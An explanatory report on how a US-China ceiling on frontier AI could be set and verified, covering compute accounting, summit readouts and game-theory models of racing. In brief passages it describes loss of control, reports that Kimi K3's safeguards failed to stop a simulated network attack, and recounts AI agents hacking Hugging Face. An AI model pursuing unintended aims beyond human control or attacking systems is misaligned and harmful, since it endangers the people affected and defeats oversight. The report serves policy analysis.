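# A US-China limit on frontier AI capabilities: how a ceiling could be set and verified

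## What a capability ceiling is and what a treaty would have to check

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or on an input, such as computing power, used as a proxy for ability. Some researchers want the United States and China to adopt one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, including unreleased ones. No such ceiling is in force. The two governments have discussed AI at summits and expressed concern about its risks, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), while Chinese developers have been closing the gap with American ones.

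The political model is détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Rivals in a détente keep competing and spying on each other, but they accept particular limits because each can check that the other keeps to them. A promise to stop at some level of AI would be worth little to either side without a way to detect cheating. Whether cheating can be detected depends a good deal on how companies build these systems.

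### How a frontier model is made

The work starts with AI chips, processors built for the huge volume of arithmetic that AI needs. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates. Developers and cloud companies install the chips in data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of them, with the power supply and cooling they need.

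Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. The unit is convenient but crude, because memory and the links between chips also affect performance, especially when running a finished model. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

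A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model is good at predicting text and other data. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage used to be small, but laboratories have put more and more into it. Epoch AI notes that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when this shift took place. Running the finished model for users is called inference. These activities are hard to tell apart because inference can use the same chips as training, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce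 the attempts.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It roughly equals the number of chips times the operations each sustains per second times the seconds they run. Ten thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (about 40 percent of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision), would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a country has can therefore work out the largest model it could have trained in a given time.

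Chips and data centres leave most of the physical traces. Factories make the chips, ships and aircraft carry them, and the buildings draw power and give off heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts. Data and algorithms leave almost nothing to see, and anyone can copy them. Computing power is physical, countable and in few hands, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it one of the most promising things to verify. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference fall in between. They all consume electricity in the same buildings, so an observer outside the fence may see that a data centre is busy without learning what it is running.

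### Four forms of ceiling

The simplest ceiling is a fixed halt. From an agreed date, neither country trains anything more capable than what already exists. A halt is easy to state, and any large new training run would breach it. But it freezes the ranking on that date, which the country in second place may not accept, and it does not settle whether a developer may keep improving an old model with more reinforcement learning.

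A limit on training compute lets work continue below a set number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, uses this kind of limit as a working example and treats it as a proxy. Scher and Thiergart write that, ideally, countries might permit a system based on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough for a stated use, but they judge the present understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that. The weakness of a compute limit is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If methods improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year.

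A limit on tested capability comes closest to what the parties care about. Under such a limit, no model may score above a given mark on a capability evaluation, a test of what it can do in dangerous areas such as cyberattack or weapons design. But developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, so a model the treaty forbids may already exist by the time it is tested. The limit also requires good tests, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

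The last form lets capability or compute rise, but no faster than an agreed pace, so that safety research has time to keep up. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). At that pace, compute grows about 36-fold in three years, while a treaty that allowed growth of 50 percent a year would permit a little over a threefold rise. Inspectors would have to measure capability or compute repeatedly, whereas under a halt they would only have to detect whether something new had appeared.

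Under any of the four, a compute overhang can build up as chips and ideas accumulate while the limit holds. If the limit fails, whoever owns those chips and ideas can jump ahead suddenly. A limit on training alone does not stop a country from buying chips.

### Why the question concerns two countries

Most of the world's advanced computing power is in the United States, and China is the only other country with both a large stock of it and developers near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

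Much of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch AI notes that even this leaves out computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because the country's data are so opaque. The US clearly leads in hardware, but a treaty would require knowing the exact size of that lead, which remains uncertain.

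The gap between the models themselves is much narrower, and analysts disagree about how narrow. On Epoch AI's composite score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at one kind of coding test. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

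Later measurements do not support that headline. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 on its general index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, as with most of the leading Chinese models) trailed the overall leader by three points. The gap was 12 points on the new version, in which most of the test material is private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, though the firm also changed several of the tests at the same time. The most recent estimate, in the machine-learning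 writer Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier.

These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Still, a US lead of roughly three to eight months explains why a limit would have to involve both countries. Chinese developers could plausibly catch up within a year if only the United States stopped, while China would fall further behind if it stopped alone.

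There is a serious case that no treaty is needed. Scher and Thiergart concede that if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern the frontier through domestic law, at least for a while. Hardware forecasts lend this some support. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory. The record of Chinese models supports the case less, because China has stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the world's compute. Even a treaty between the two countries would not be quite enough, because Taiwan makes the chips and developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among the challenges.

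### What a ceiling should prevent

Loss of control is the harm that most directly motivates a limit on capability itself. It occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Researchers are working on two defences: alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend, and control, the effort to keep it from causing serious harm even if alignment fails. If capability advances faster than both, a ceiling gives researchers time to catch up. How high the ceiling can safely be depends on how well the two defences work.

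Misuse requires only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. Kimi K3 is a recent example of such a model. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this was some way short of a real break-in. But nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and The Decoder reports that UK AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber skills of open models. A ceiling aimed at misuse therefore has to cover what developers release as well as what they train.

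The third harm is a destabilising military advantage. One state might gain a system able to cripple its rival's defences, and the rival's fear that this was about to happen could be enough to start a crisis. Inspectors have to detect a violation, and governments have to respond, within the breakout time, which is the time a party needs to reach a decisive advantage once it starts to cheat. A ceiling just below the dangerous level makes that time short, and a large compute overhang makes it shorter still.

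### The claims a treaty would need to check

Verification covers the processes and tools that give one party grounds to believe that another is keeping to an agreement. States can do some of it without permission, using satellites, signals intelligence and other ways of watching from outside, known as national technical means. The rest requires cooperation from the country being inspected. Whatever form the ceiling takes, the two governments would have to check some or all of four claims, and an error in one carries over into those after it.

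1. How many AI chips exist. Each side would declare its stock, and the other would compare the declaration with factory output and trade records. The margin for error is wide at present: the gap between the low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, equals sixteen data centres the size of Horinger.

2. Where the chips are. Inspectors could count them and leave cameras behind, or the chips could report their own location through attestation, a signed statement produced by hardware. Scher and Thiergart would track chips in preference to hunting for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many small sites.

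3. What the chips are running. A data centre would keep a log of its work and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. One way to test such a log is recomputation, in which a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware to see whether it gives the declared result.

4. How capable and how safe the resulting model is. Here the verifier needs capability evaluations, proof that the model under test is the one the developer actually uses, and, if the treaty asks for it, a safety case. Much of this might fall to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. A limit on training compute could do without this fourth check, at least on paper, but a limit on tested capability could not.

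## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI capability, training compute or the speed of development. Since 2024 they have agreed to hold talks, to open a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two countries also reached a broader understanding about military AI at a meeting in November 2026, but it does not appear in the Chinese accounts of that meeting.

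Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Readouts are weak evidence because each side writes its own, nobody signs them, and either side can omit what the other thought important. Comparing two readouts of the same meeting is still worthwhile, because a government will find it harder to disown a promise it published itself than one a foreign official described on television.

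### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The talks produced no joint statement or binding commitments. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Biden left office without a second round of talks.

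On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts of the meeting. The commitment restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit the capabilities of any system. It is also narrow, since either military could let AI analyse warning data or suggest targets as long as a person makes the final decision.

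Neither government can check that the other is keeping its promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Checking would require inspecting the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which no nuclear power allows a rival to do. Both may keep the promise anyway, because neither has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. A ceiling on frontier AI would be much harder to maintain without verification, because each side might expect to gain by secretly exceeding it.

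### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). During the Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither nuclear power could gain by striking first. The two governments now apply the phrase to their whole relationship. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their readouts and found that they meant different things by it. Liu, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let the Americans promote deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine. The phrase is loose enough that it could cover a later AI agreement, but it sets no limit that an inspector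 could check.

Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed about AI. Chow (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed in May to launch a new round of safety talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. The formal agreement came only in September, which fits Lim and Kok's account better. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

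### Washington, September 2026

The US and China developed their AI dialogue within trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Lim and Kok report that Bessent told reporters the dialogue was now in place and the two sides might meet again in two months. He had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work.

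Twelve days earlier, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's model. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published a list of results. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from both lists. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is from the State Council, China's cabinet.

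| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

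In both columns, the two governments promise to talk again and to set up a channel, which makes this the firmest AI agreement of the Trump-Xi meetings. The difference in dates is small, though only the American wording allowed an earlier meeting.

The two sides' different names for the technology could matter more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he dislikes the term "AI", and his administration uses the new term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A treaty that capped "super intelligence" without defining it might therefore cover every chatbot now on sale, or no existing system at all.

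Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI item seventh of eight, between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. According to the same document, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

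Anyone can check whether a meeting takes place, and either government can test a communication line, but neither can tell whether the other is reporting its incidents honestly. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun sees it as an advantage that the mechanism does not require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

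Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The channel also connects governments, while many AI incidents begin inside companies. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government can warn the other about such an incident only if the company tells it in time. Under a later treaty, the two governments might use the same line to raise suspected breaches, but neither September text provides for that.

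### Shenzhen, November 2026

Expectations for the next meeting were higher. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said the two sides might make AI cooperation one of the meeting's results. At a dinner in New York on 11 November, Bessent said AI would be a main subject. The Chinese broadcaster Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that he hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and exchange standards for testing large models. His hope for a channel suggests that the incident channel agreed in September was not yet working. Exchanging testing standards would have mattered more for a ceiling, because a limit on tested capability needs tests that both governments accept.

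Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement commits neither side to anything the other could check.

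The Chinese readouts do not contain the phrase. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this broad principle as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. It uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" in Trump's remarks but the ordinary word for AI in Xi's. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability" relationship. The plan could have a section on AI, though neither readout includes a commitment to one.

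Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in an interview recounted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the third would cover only the start of a large operation. A negotiator would have to pick one version and define "major".

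This understanding is broader than the Lima statement but less well documented, since neither Xinhua readout records it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Verification would be difficult under any wording, because an outside observer couldn't distinguish a strike that an officer had considered for an hour from one approved in two seconds on a machine's advice.

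It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as promised. Trump and Xi talked about AI at their summit, which could count as a meeting on a loose reading. But neither Xinhua readout mentions a session of the dialogue, nor does Bessent in AsiaOne's account of the interview. If officials met separately, they have said little about it. The leaders' next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariff cuts and the trade truce to settle.

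### What each government wants, and who would negotiate

Neither government supports slowing down. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Earlier in the month he had accepted guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Some in the industry support a slowdown, notably Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he too believes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

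The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously, and after the September summit it called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But it objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American wish to widen the gap as the main problem. Chen still expects cooperation on some shared interests.

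These positions conflict over where to set a limit. A halt would keep China in second place, and its government objects to anything that stops it catching up. Bessent and Trump want to keep the American lead, which a higher shared ceiling would let China close. A deal would need one government to care more about the technology's danger than about who is ahead, and neither expresses that priority in its 2026 statements.

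Mainly economic officials now run the talks, which is natural for tariffs, but negotiating a ceiling would have to involve others. On the American side, the Commerce Department administers the export controls and houses the testing body CAISI, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would have to judge whether China was cheating. Bessent has voiced differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions, but later played them down. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

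The Foreign Ministry led China's delegation in Geneva, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in the September talks. Yang and Wang list both He and Foreign Minister Wang Yi among those present in Shenzhen. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates public AI services, and the armed forces would have to accept any inspections. So would companies, since they own most of the data centres and models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the present arrangement leaves out the private sector.

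### What the public says

The American public is more supportive of limits on AI than US policy is. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, 80 percent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But 79 percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

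A survey of 2,000 US adults that autumn, for the Future of Life Institute, came closer to measuring support for a ceiling. Sixty-four percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to support. Neither result measures support for a verified agreement with China, which would require Americans to accept Chinese inspectors and perhaps a smaller lead in AI. Both surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026.

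The closest evidence on Chinese public opinion is about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban and educated than the population as a whole. The figure does not show that the Chinese public would oppose a ceiling, because people can like AI products and still want strict rules for the most powerful systems.

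### Do chip controls help or hurt?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips again. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres outside China that rent significant amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

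One view is that such controls give China a reason to negotiate. If they slow Chinese developers, the United States can offer to ease them in return for a limit. The rental rule does appear to hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses rental access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026).

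Others argue that controls destroy the trust a deal needs and make China harder to influence. Asia Times (2026) found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some of them thought the US was interested in talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the November curbs would test a fragile détente.

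Bessent gave some evidence for the self-sufficiency argument when he told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best that China may buy under licence. If Chinese buyers are turning down chips they are allowed to have, an offer of more chips of that kind is worth little in a negotiation. Access to foreign data centres looks like a stronger offer.

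So far the controls have neither stopped the talks nor produced any visible concession. Xi met Trump three days after the announcement and still called for coordination on AI safety. Neither the Chinese readouts nor Bessent's interview mentions any offer to ease controls in exchange for a limit, and without such an offer the leverage argument has not really been tested. Bessent's case for keeping the lead suggests he may not see the controls as something to trade.

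A narrower argument for safety talks holds whatever happens to the US export controls on chips. Former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A ceiling would also require Washington to know how many chips China has, and the controls make that harder to find out. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, but their owners have little reason to admit to having them while the United States is trying to cut off the supply. A treaty would probably have to offer some kind of amnesty before counting could begin.

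## Theory: when a mutual limit holds between rivals

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and China wants to catch up, but both could be better off under a shared limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to analyze whether they would keep to one. The models are small, often with two players, two choices each and a few numbers for how much each player values each outcome. They are useful mainly for showing which of those numbers a deal depends on.

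### The race as a two-player game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, presents about the simplest model of such a rivalry. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work carefully or to accelerate by cutting back on safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, war or losing control of the system.

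If the other country is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating also brings a loss of c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 (invented figures), the gain is 16, so the country does better by accelerating only if c is below 16.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country if c = 10 | Payoff to the first country if c = 30 |
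|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does (66 against 60 if the rival is careful, 50 against 34 if it accelerates), so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by both being careful. When c is 30, a country whose rival is careful does best by being careful too. But if the rival accelerates, the shared cost is coming anyway, so the best reply is to accelerate. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the countries can get stuck in the one where both accelerate, which is worse for both.

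The role of verification depends on the game. In the coordination game, neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply, so verification only has to provide reassurance. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it fully trusts the other to comply, so verification has to lead to a penalty. Much of the public argument about AI assumes a prisoner's dilemma, an assumption that the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes.

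Rivals may not even face a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always skip safety earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while two safe players earn 59 each. Mutual caution is better only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. At lower risk, two governments that believed these figures would have no reason to want a limit.

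Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with a chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it. Both countries promise to be careful, and if one breaks the promise, the other accelerates in every later round. That threat deters cheating only if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose the payoffs are those in the c = 10 column, and each round without AGI gives 3 to each country if both are careful, 2 to each if both race, and 4 to a country that accelerates alone. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the promise then holds when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but not when the chance is 70 percent. So a pact of this kind is easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, which is also when governments feel least need for one.

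### How much fear is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a government would have to fear losing control before it preferred to pause. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence against that. In this model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

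For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two cost thresholds. Above about 1.6, each country prefers to pause if the other does. Only above about 8.9 will a country pause while its rival races. In the wide band between the thresholds, which the paper calls the Trust world, the outcome depends on whether each country believes the other will pause.

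A lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause than the country behind. If the leader is far enough ahead to win 73 percent of the time, it will accept a mutual pause once the cost reaches about 0.4, while the laggard will accept one only at 2.8. The laggard gains more from cutting corners, which fits China's objection to any limit that would stop it from catching up. If the lead is even larger, the leader may pause on its own while the laggard races to overtake it.

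Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in a state's self-interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their "pause" is milder than a ceiling because one country still wins, but with maximum safety.

A rival might still race if it thought the prize was large enough to outweigh any realistic fear. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the size of the prize and the size of the danger have the same cause. A superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that is when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country gains no advantage from a system it doesn't control, and cautiously concludes that governments should "modestly lower" the benefits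 they expect from racing.

### Knowing more about a rival can make things worse

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), more information makes the race less safe. The model has several teams, each with a randomly assigned level of skill. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", or how much each team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

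The model's formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity whose skill levels span a range 1.5 times as wide as the range of safety choices. The chance is 25 percent if neither team knows either team's skill, 50 percent if each knows only its own, and 52 percent if both know everything. When skills are public, a leader cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival but can be careful if its lead is large. Halving the enmity lowers the three figures to 0, 33 and 30 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore saw more promise in building trust and merging projects than in controlling information.

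Their teams have no agreement, though, and they learn about each other's ability, whereas an inspector under a treaty would mainly report whether the other side had stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that learn whether their rival has stopped, and notes that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can stop for good at any time, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the delay is usually too long, a firm that stops first falls behind and gains nothing, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. In the paper's worked example, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

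Faster detection does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection then tempts each firm to keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. In one example, where each firm gives the other only about an 8 percent chance of being rational, the two can agree to stop together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 units. With shorter delays that agreement fails, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes workable again only when the delay is below about 0.6, because one firm can then stop first and expect the other to follow promptly. For a treaty, this suggests that moderately fast monitoring could be worse than either slow or very fast monitoring, at least between governments that deeply distrust each other.

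### When complying pays

How good would the inspectors have to be? Let G be what a country gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability of detection, with the value of complying set at zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Complying is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

p > G/(G + L).

If a secret lead is worth 100 and the penalty for getting caught is 25, inspectors need a more than 80 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. If the penalty is 100, they need more than 50 percent, and if it is 300, more than 25 percent. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, but only if the other country would really impose them. The most believable penalty is that it would start racing again, which might not do much to deter a cheat with a long head start.

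*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this head start as the defector's probability of winning. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0. If detection is rapid, the first country to defect has roughly an even chance of winning. Assuming that losing is also worth 0, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would get by complying. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, its expected payoff from defecting rises to 1.44, which is more than it would get by complying.

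### Detection time against breakout time

The condition must therefore include time, because detection and response must both fit within the breakout time. Suppose that the gain from cheating is twice the loss from getting caught, so p must exceed 67 percent. Suppose also that a cheat needs 12 months to reach a decisive advantage, inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding the violation, and the other government takes four months to respond effectively. Inspectors must then find the violation in the first eight months, and the chance that they do is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the deal fails.

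The limit could still hold with better inspectors, since a 20 percent monthly chance of detection adds up to 83 percent over the same eight months. A faster government response could also be enough. If it takes one month instead of four, inspectors have 11 months and, at the original monthly chance, a 69 percent chance of detection, which is just enough. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and how to respond can therefore help as much as adding another satellite. These figures overstate the chance of detection, however, because they treat every month as a fresh chance. If inspectors miss a secret site in January for a good reason, they will probably miss it in February too.

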